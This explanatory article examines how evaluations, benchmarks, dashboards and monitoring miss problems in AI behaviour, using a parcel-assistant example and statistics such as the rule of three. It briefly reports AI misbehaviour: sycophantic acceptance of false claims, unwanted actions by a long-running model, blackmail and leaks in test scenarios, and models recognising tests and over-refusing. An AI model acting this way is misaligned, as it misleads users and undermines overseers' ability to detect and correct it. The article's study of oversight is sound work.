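# Limits of metrics and dashboards for detecting problems in AI behaviour

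## What overseers of AI systems measure and what they notice

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to respond to what users type and, increasingly, to operate other software for them. Because engineers train the model rather than write its behaviour line by line, they have to test and observe it to find out how it behaves. An overseer is anyone responsible for judging whether such a system behaves acceptably, such as a member of the developer's staff, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Overseers look for concerns, which are behaviours, or signs of behaviours, that might be harmful or unintended and that an overseer would want to know about.

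Most of the evidence that overseers of AI systems receive is numerical, but some comes from testers' remarks or customers' complaints, and several serious problems were first noticed that way.

### Checks before release

Testing begins while the model is still in training. An evaluation is a test that gives a model predetermined inputs and scores what it does. The grader, which assigns the score, can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model. A model's evaluation suite consists of all the evaluations its developer runs on it, usually before release.

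The best-known evaluations are capability benchmarks, which are fixed, shared sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of graduate-level science questions. Because the tasks are the same for every model, people can compare one model's 80% with another's 70%. Developers run benchmarks to decide whether a new version improves enough on the old one to go forward, and independent researchers run them so that buyers and governments can compare products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company reviews updates to ChatGPT, describes such scores as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users.

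Safety evaluations use the same method with different test material. The tester asks for harmful instructions, or sets up a situation in which a bad answer could hurt somebody, and the grader records whether the model refuses, offers a safer alternative or helps. Some safety evaluations can block a release if the result is bad enough. At OpenAI in early 2025, the ones that could do so mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, while tests for invented facts and deception were used more to track progress. OpenAI described this practice in a post, where it also promised to make invented facts and deception grounds for blocking a release.

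Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which it publishes the model's test results, lists evaluations of safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing, dangerous capabilities, the capacity for sabotage, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested). Outside evaluators add their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, collaborates with Anthropic to simulate work inside an AI company and see how a model would behave if staff used it for safety research. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes this work. Companies and governments base some highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

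In red teaming, specialists or automated systems try to make the model misbehave by any means they can find, rather than working from a fixed list of inputs. They use methods such as role play, misleading instructions and asking the same question in many different ways. Developers run red teams themselves and also invite outsiders. Red teams produce a list of weaknesses, each with a transcript, which is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did in one session. Developers use the list to decide what to repair before launch and which safeguards to add.

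Hands-on testing is looser still. Experienced staff talk to the new model for a while and form an impression of it. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks" and says it is meant to catch what automated evaluations or A/B tests might miss. The people making the launch decision choose how much weight to give that impression.

The last step is a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the developer compares the averages. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and how much people use the product. If the new version does better, the developer has a reason to give it to everyone.

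Companies that build AI models do much of the safety evaluation themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 after looking at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So the people who run the checks usually work for the organisation that wants to launch the model.

### Checks during and after release

In a staged release, the developer opens the model to a limited group first and widens access later. This lets the developer observe a sample of real use while the model is still easy to withdraw, and helps it decide whether to expand access, wait or pull back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company gave limited internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing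 evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that when it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but it gives no counts.

Live monitoring continues for as long as people use the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines it as any kind of measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial operation. The paper argues that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because controlled conditions do not reproduce the variety of real use and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions.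 Its six categories of monitoring include whether the system still works as intended, its security, its legal compliance and its large-scale effects on people.

Either the model's developer or the company that built a product on the model does the monitoring. They use the results to decide whether to repair the system or return to an earlier version, and as material for the next round of tests. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues judged that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring were only beginning to form.

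### The gap between test results and use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. It gives three causes: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, a good benchmark score does not reliably predict behaviour with real users, and nobody can write tests in advance for every way people will use a general-purpose system or every way it will fail.

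In one of the report's examples, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report takes this to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. That seems slightly too strong, because somebody measured this increase after thinking to look for those errors.

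### One behaviour as a metric, on a dashboard and in a remark

A metric is a number computed by a fixed rule from a system's behaviour or use. A dashboard is a continuously updated display of metrics from a system in use, often with thresholds that raise alerts. An informal signal is evidence of a concern but does not come from a fixed measurement rule.

Suppose a parcel company's customer-service assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week. In 2,000 of them, the customer makes a complaint that the company's records contradict, such as reporting a parcel missing after signing for it. The assistant used to accept 100 of these false complaints a week and refund the customer. After an update, it accepts 600.

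The share of false complaints that the assistant accepts rises from 5% to 30%, so a metric tracking that share would show the change very clearly. But someone has to have defined that metric, and computing it requires checking each complaint against the delivery records.

The company's dashboard also tracks refunds and customer satisfaction. If the assistant previously paid 4,000 refunds a week for all reasons, the 500 new ones raise the refund rate from 4.0% to 4.5%, which does not trigger an alert set at 5%. Satisfaction goes up. If every customer leaves a rating, and each of the 500 newly refunded customers gives five stars instead of two, the weekly average rises by 500 × 3 ÷ 100,000, or 0.015 of a star. Anyone glancing at the dashboard would see no sign of a problem, and perhaps a slight improvement.

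The informal signal comes from a clerk who handles disputed deliveries. She writes to a colleague that the assistant has just apologised for losing a parcel that the customer signed for, the fourth such case she has seen since Monday. She is right, and her message identifies the exact behaviour, which neither line on the dashboard does. But it cannot show that anything has changed, because the assistant was already accepting 100 false complaints a week before the update, and she might have come across four of those too.

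### Where a concern gets lost

A problem in an AI system's behaviour can go unaddressed for four reasons: nobody measures the behaviour, the metric captures something else, the behaviour is too rare or too diluted to change the metric noticeably, or somebody notices it but nobody acts.

The parcel company did not count accepted false complaints because nobody had expected them to be a problem. Leading developers are in the same position with less predictable systems. OpenAI concluded from its 2026 experience that no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behaviour. Regulators face a further difficulty because they cannot use tests that a developer ran and kept to itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*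 (2026), a news report that relays Reuters. Only nine releases had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis rightly warns that a missing publication does not prove a missing test, but outsiders cannot tell an unpublished test from one that was never run.

Satisfaction ratings rise when an assistant gives in to users, because people like to hear that they are right, so the ratings measure something other than what overseers intend. Safety scores can fail in the same way. Business Standard describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers pointed out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, although a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. Both problems concern what researchers call construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. *Benchmarked Yet Not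 Measured* (2026), an analysis of 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient benchmark as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is valid. The 28 cases show that this happens, but because they were chosen, they can't show how often.

Totals dilute rare problems. The prevalence of the parcel company's problem, the share of conversations in which it occurs, rose from 0.1% to 0.6% after the update. Had the company first tried the new version in an A/B test covering 1,000 conversations, it could have expected about 45 refunds where the old version would have produced 40. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about six in either direction, so a competent analyst would have correctly reported no detectable difference in the number of refunds.

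The clerk's message is an example of the last point of loss if her colleague sympathises but does nothing about it. Larger organisations also fail to act on warnings, sometimes after a proper discussion. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model although some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, and withdrew it within days. Sometimes the overseer who sees the problem has no authority over it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in UK AI regulation.

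### The case for numbers and the case for judgement

People who work on AI oversight tend to start from one of two positions, and both have good reasons behind them.

People who favour metrics argue that measurements can be repeated. Running the same 500 prompts on last month's model and this month's allows a meaningful comparison, whereas a tester's judgement of whether the new model feels worse depends on what she remembers and what she was told to expect. Even professional red teaming has this weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming results are reproducible, since they vary with the team's members and instructions. Impressions can also be wrong. The same report cites a study in which software developers believed that AI tools were making them faster, but experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks. A manager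 facing a launch deadline can also dismiss a colleague's unease much more easily than a failed test whose threshold he agreed to in advance.

Those who put judgement first reply that somebody has to decide what a metric will count before an unexpected problem appears. A person reading a conversation can notice problems nobody asked her to check for, such as a polite, fluent and quick assistant being wrong about a parcel. She can also see what kind of error it is, which a two-point fall in an average doesn't show.

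The clerk's four parcels are a fair test of the disagreement. An overseer who favours measurement would rightly ask how many such parcels there had been the week before, but nobody in the company had a reason to count them until the clerk wrote her message.

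## Checking what an evaluation score measures

Suppose the clerk's manager says the assistant can't be agreeing to false statements because it scored 92% on an honesty benchmark before launch. Whether that score is relevant to the parcels depends on the benchmark's questions and how its makers scored the answers. An overseer can find out most of this by reading the documentation and a few dozen questions before running any tests.

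### Four links to test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. The phenomenon is the abstract thing people want to measure, and the task stands in for it. The metric turns the model's answers into a number, which people then use to support a claim. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the right one. The claim is usually that a high-scoring model reasons well.

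An overseer writes down a definition of the property a score is meant to measure, including what the definition leaves out. If two colleagues would define honesty differently, an honesty score can't settle an argument between them. She also checks whether the property has separate parts. The GSM8K paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two failed.

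One check on the task is whether a model could have the ability and still fail, or lack it and still pass. A model might reason well through a GSM8K problem but get a multiplication wrong, which is why the benchmark's makers gave their own model a calculator. It might also pass without much reasoning if the questions were in its training data. Models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar problems, and Bean and colleagues think such contamination is the likely reason.

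A quick test of the metric is to work out what an empty strategy would score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, a benchmark that shows a model 571 records of AI agents at work (agents are models that operate software tools) and asks whether each record is unsafe. The correct answer is "unsafe" for 52.7% of them. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

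F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had an F1 below 0.690, the score of a program that ignores the record. All five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree, but anyone choosing by F1 would have ranked them below that program.

She checks the claim last, comparing it with what the other links can support. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are less comfortable with claims that it measures "logical reasoning".

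### Five kinds of validity

Researchers in psychology and education have long had terms for the ways a test can fail to measure what it should, and people who study AI benchmarks have borrowed those terms.

Content validity is the degree to which an evaluation's tasks cover every important aspect of what it is meant to measure. Some maths benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from those questions leaves out arithmetic with large numbers, which is hard for language models.

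Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting people care about. Some benchmarks test whether a model can turn a plain-English request into a working database query, which real analysts do at work. Others test whether it can tell what the characters in an invented conversation believe. That may be a good way to isolate one skill, but it is further from anything a customer would want done.

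A score has predictive validity if it forecasts performance in another setting. Wang and colleagues combined models' results on two exam-style knowledge benchmarks and compared them with success at 40 simulated retail tasks. Across 20 models the rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, so the knowledge scores gave a fair idea of which models would do the retail work well. Three safety scores did not detectably improve that forecast, but with so few models the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

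Two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, a property called convergent validity. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, passes one such check. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that its scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get round a model's refusals. That figure comes from only 19 models, and its plausible range runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

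Discriminant validity is the opposite requirement, that a test of one thing should not rank models the same way as tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model.

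### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

To see how often benchmark papers deal with these problems, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic articles. Twenty-nine expert reviewers went through the remaining 522, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

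The reviewers' answers are also measurements, and they can be unreliable. The researchers compared two separate reviews for each of 46 randomly chosen papers and found moderate agreement, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The broad patterns are therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, giving harmlessness as one example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others usually can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

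The reviewers recorded what researchers did and reported but did not check whether the scores were wrong, so their findings don't show that benchmarks are useless. A benchmark can rank models correctly even if its paper contains no significance test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. An overseer will often have to audit a benchmark herself, because nearly half of these papers contain no evidence that the benchmark is valid.

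### One harmlessness score, link by link

AgentHarm is a useful benchmark to practise on, because its name invites a large claim.

Harmlessness could mean that a model refuses malicious requests, that it avoids causing damage by accident, or that it never turns against the people it works for. AgentHarm covers the first of these by testing whether an agent will carry out a harmful multi-step task when a user asks for one.

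Wang and colleagues used the 44 harmful behaviours in the public test set, which fall into eight categories. They ran each model once.

For each behaviour, a language model checks the agent's work against a list of criteria and records the fraction that the agent met. Wang and colleagues averaged these fractions and subtracted the result from 1, so a higher score means less harm done. The benchmark's software also records refusals, but these do not enter the score. A model that refuses four tasks out of five and completes the fifth perfectly scores 0.8. A model that attempts every task but meets only a fifth of the criteria on each also scores 0.8. A company would want to treat these two models very differently, especially if it planned to make the second one more competent.

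Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, among the 18 models that completed all three of the main benchmarks. The same model was close to chance at telling unsafe agent records from safe ones. When testers hid an attacker's instructions in the material it was reading, it followed them in about two-thirds of the valid trials. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused nearly every harmful task or was too weak to finish them.

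The claim that 0.89 supports is therefore narrow: on one run of these 44 tasks, the model completed little of the harm that the user requested. Even a perfect score of 1.0 would leave an overseer not knowing:

- whether the model refused or tried and failed, and so whether a more capable successor would do as well
- whether it also turns down innocent requests, since a model that refuses everything scores 1.0
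- what it does when a user disguises the request with a jailbreak
- how it handles kinds of harm outside the eight categories
- whether it would do harm that nobody asked for, such as blackmailing someone in order to reach a goal (Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios)
- whether the grader judged the work correctly, and whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

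She could resolve the first two with fairly little effort by asking for the refusal counts and by running a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

### Estimating the abilities behind many scores

An audit like this takes one benchmark at a time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate what a whole collection of benchmarks measures, using a method from psychology. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as openness directly, so they ask people many questions and infer the trait from the pattern of answers. The simplest version of the method is the latent factor model:

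x = Lf + e

In the factor model x = Lf + e, x is a language model's list of benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, or factors. L is a table of loadings, the weights that determine how much each ability contributes to each benchmark score, and e is the error specific to each benchmark. If several maths benchmarks are valid, they should all load heavily on the same ability (convergent validity), while a geography quiz should load lightly on it (discriminant validity).

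Language models complicate this because they tend to get better at almost everything as they get bigger, so a plain factor model is likely to find one very large "ability" that mostly reflects size. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, accounts for size by making each ability depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It then relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve, because multiple-choice scores tend to level off near the guessing rate at one end and 100% at the other.

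Kearns fitted the alternatives to the results of 4,395 publicly available AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes counting objects, spotting sarcasm and following a chain of swaps. In the plain statistical model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the tasks. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and matched fairly recognisable groups of tasks, such as simple counting, common-sense judgement and keeping track of many steps.

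The evidence for including size is mixed, although Kearns presents this result as a success for it. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the separation seems to come from the curve. Adding size improved the statistics that reward simplicity and slightly worsened those that measure fit alone. Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted how the best-performing fifth of models would do on it. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

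Kearns's study has other limits. Kearns let the software find the factors rather than testing a theory about which abilities exist, used only multiple-choice questions, and included no safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a related method to eight safety benchmarks, with results from 134 models, and finds that three factors fit best. One factor is strictness of refusal, with tests of harmful requests at one end and a test of unnecessary refusals at the other. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, belongs to a different factor whose correlation with strictness is 0.01. Averaging the eight scores into a single "safety" number would hide the difference between a model that refuses a lot and one that avoids falsehoods.

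### Why selecting on a metric weakens it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the reason is arithmetic that applies even when everyone is honest.

Suppose that a metric equals a model's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent. Both have an average of 0 and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. A developer tests many versions of a model and picks one that scores 3, meaning three standard deviations of quality above the average. Because quality and error behave identically, neither is likelier to have supplied the larger part of that 3, so the expected contribution of each is 1.5. The general formula for bell curves gives the same answer:

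expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error) = 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5.

Selecting by the metric still helped, since the chosen version is probably well above average. But its score is 1.5 higher than its actual quality, and this gap grows with the score, so a score of 6 would be 3 too high.

Pressure to do well on the metric can also make the error larger. Bean and colleagues point out that once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers keep whichever techniques happen to suit it, and over time these techniques fit the benchmark better than they fit the ability it is meant to measure. If that raised the variance of the error from 1 to 4, a score of 3 would imply an expected quality of 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.6.

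Retesting the chosen model on questions not used to select it removes some of the exaggeration. In the original example, its expected second score is 1.5, because the lucky error does not carry over. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers hold back some questions for this purpose. However, new questions of the same kind will not remove an error in the test's design. If general knowledge raises scores on an honesty test, it will also raise scores on new questions written the same way.

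### Whether safety benchmarks mostly track general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for that sort of design error. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the main pattern of differences between models across 12 ordinary benchmarks. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. In these results from the paper, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

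| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
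| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with models' general capability. They warned that a developer could therefore present a generally stronger model as a safer one, which they called safetywashing.

TruthfulQA shows how this could mislead the clerk's manager. A model is truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match what it "believes". A bigger model has learned more facts and so does better on TruthfulQA, without necessarily being more honest. If the assistant's 92% came from a benchmark like that, the manager would learn little from it about whether the assistant gives in to a customer who is wrong. The sycophancy benchmark is much closer to the clerk's concern, and the more capable models did worse on it.

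A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A test of correct answers, for example, measures something people need. Ren and colleagues take a high correlation to mean that the measured property will probably improve anyway as models do, and that safety researchers should work on other problems. They also warn that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly made test might correlate with nothing.

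Later work by Desai and colleagues supports part of the earlier finding and complicates the rest. They collected results on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and of unnecessary refusal clearly measured something other than capability, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

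Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed only weakly. Scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the concept the benchmarks were supposed to share. When the researchers looked only at whether a language model did the grading, the concept no longer helped predict agreement. They do not conclude that the benchmarks were badly built, because "bias" or "refusal" may each refer to several different things. Even so, an overseer who sees two "refusal" scores agree should check whether the same kind of grader produced both.

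The correlation between scores can also depend on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off across seven models, in which those that resisted harmful tasks on AgentHarm seemed worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64, but across 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks moved from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40, but the uncertainty is too wide to tell whether the relationship had changed.

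Some of the safety benchmarks that developers like to quote can fairly be said to track mostly capability, but that claim is too strong for safety benchmarks in general. When a developer reports that a new model is safer than the last, an overseer should ask how much the capability scores rose at the same time, and how closely that benchmark has followed capability across a few dozen recent models.

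## Working out what a clean test result rules out

Suppose the parcel company repairs its assistant, runs a small trial and asks somebody to read 500 randomly chosen conversations from the trial. She finds no accepted false complaints. She is looking for exactly the problem the clerk reported, but 500 conversations are not many. Even before the bad update, the assistant accepted a false complaint in 0.1% of conversations. At that rate, a reader would find none in 500 conversations about 61% of the time.

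A result of "no problems found" is therefore compatible with a range of rates, and an overseer can calculate where that range ends.

### The rule of three

Call the prevalence p, and assume that the conversations are independent, so that a problem in one makes a problem in another no more or less likely. Each conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The overseer wants the value of p at which a completely clean sample becomes implausible, which usually means a 5% chance:

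(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The reader's 500 clean conversations give an upper bound of 0.6%, the same as the rate after the bad update. Her test just about rules out that the new version is as bad as the one it replaces, but it can't show whether the new version is better than the original.

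With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound falls to 0.1%. A service that handles a million conversations a day could still have 1,000 cases a day. Bringing the bound down to one case a day would take three million clean conversations.

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would have turned up at least one case at least 95% of the time. An overseer who wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6. Finding one case in 3,000 conversations raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, a smaller change than people might expect.

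The rule also shows how rare a problem a planned test could catch. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

### Allowing for missed cases

So far the reader has noticed every accepted false complaint in front of her. If her sensitivity is s, the share of real cases that she detects, a conversation produces a detected case with probability p × s. Putting p × s in place of p and solving for n gives the number of clean conversations she needs:

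n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × s)

For small rates, the upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ (n × s), where n is the number of conversations read and s is the share of cases the reader catches. A reader who misses half the cases therefore has to read twice as many conversations to get the same bound as a reader who catches them all.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had to decide how many transcripts to check before ruling out that 5% or more of them contained a particular flaw. Their figures, which match the formula, are 59 clean transcripts for a perfect reader, about 75 for people, and about 120 for scanners, which are programs that search transcripts for a described pattern. They cautiously assumed that people detect 80% of flawed transcripts and scanners detect 50%. They also assumed that somebody checks every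 flag, which removes false alarms.

The sensitivity is often a guess, because measuring it takes many confirmed cases, and rare problems have few. Sometimes it is close to zero. For example, a grader that sees only the conversation, and not the delivery records, can't tell a false complaint from a true one. With s = 0, the denominator is ln(1) = 0, so no number of clean conversations is enough.

### Where the test inputs came from

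The rule of three applies only to the population that the tester sampled from. If she draws 3,000 conversations at random from last week's customers, the bound applies only to last week's customers. If colleagues write the 3,000 conversations themselves, there is no such population, and they may not have included any false complaints.

Near-copies also weaken a clean result. Suppose the 3,000 conversations are 100 scenarios, each repeated 30 times with different names and addresses. If the assistant always treats the versions of a scenario alike, the test amounts to 100 independent trials, and its bound is 3% rather than 0.1%. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, and a larger sample of the same test doesn't correct for that.

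Developers often test models on inputs chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares four OpenAI models' results on these prompts with their behaviour in real use. For extremist content, all four models had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the prompts, but in real use the rate per 100,000 responses was 0.1 for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

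Those rates are low and the counts behind them must be small, so the 18-fold increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is a rough estimate. The hard prompts may have correctly shown that none of the models was dangerous in this respect, but the score on them stayed at zero, so it couldn't show the change.

Hard cases are much more informative when the overseer knows how common they are. About 2% of the parcel company's conversations contain a false complaint. The tester could give the new version 300 realistic false complaints instead of reading ordinary conversations. The original assistant would have accepted about 15 of them, and the badly updated one about 90. If the new version accepts none, the rule of three puts its acceptance rate at no more than 1% of false complaints, which is 0.02% of all conversations. She would need 15,000 clean ordinary conversations to establish the same limit.

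This works because the clerk had already told the company where to look. An automated search for a model's worst failures doesn't need such a tip, but it doesn't allow the same calculation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes such searches as finding where and how a model fails without measuring how probable the failure is, and proposes a way to recover the calculation.

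### Forecasting the worst query

Even with good sampling, the rule of three means that ruling out a very rare behaviour takes many tests. Researchers can reduce that number by getting more than a yes or no from each test.

A model's responses vary, so it may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Anthropic, whose alignment researchers led the work, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but succeeds after a million attempts in real use.

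The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a modest test set, sometimes by collecting many responses to it. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows, and extrapolate to the number of queries they expect after release.

In an invented example, the worst query in a typical batch of 10 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, rising to 0.2% in a batch of 100 and 0.4% in a batch of 1,000. The probability doubles with each tenfold increase in batch size, so the forecast for a million queries is 3.2%. A user who found the worst of those million queries and sent it 30 times would have about a 62% chance of getting the harmful answer. An ordinary evaluation that sent each of the original 1,000 queries once might well have found nothing.

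Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies extending the line. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Engineers use the same reasoning to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts could predict the emergence of several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Counting failures couldn't reach nearly that far, but the forecast requires assumptions that the rule of three doesn't. The pattern among the worst test queries has to continue among untested ones. The test queries also have to resemble the real ones, so a forecast from this month's jailbreaks doesn't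 cover a new technique invented next month.

A related calculation gives the chance that at least one of n future queries will be worse than some limit. If F is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is within the limit, then

chance of at least one worse query = 1 − F^n.

If 99.9% of queries are within the limit, for instance, 1,000 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one that isn't. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 7,725 queries made by rewording 309 originals 25 times each. They used 30% of the queries to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This is a much easier test than forecasting 1,000 times further, since the predicted group was only a little over twice the size of the group used to predict it.

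Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate the elicitation probabilities themselves with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the higher rate. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 clean samples from the original model would have ruled out only rates above 60 in 10,000.

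Some models may be easier to forecast than others. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method of Jones and colleagues to agents and describes fine-tuning a model so that a small set of tasks gives a more accurate forecast of its worst result.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Forecasting the worst query is useful when a single failure could be disastrous. For everyday misbehaviour, such as an assistant claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done, an overseer usually wants to know how often it will happen. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to predict this with deployment simulation, in which a new model answers a representative sample of real past conversations. It has five steps:

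1. Choose messages at random from recent conversations that users had with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add anything important to the list of known problems, fix a grading procedure for each, and calculate how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
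5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The last step exposes the forecast to failure in public, if the developer publishes both sets of numbers.
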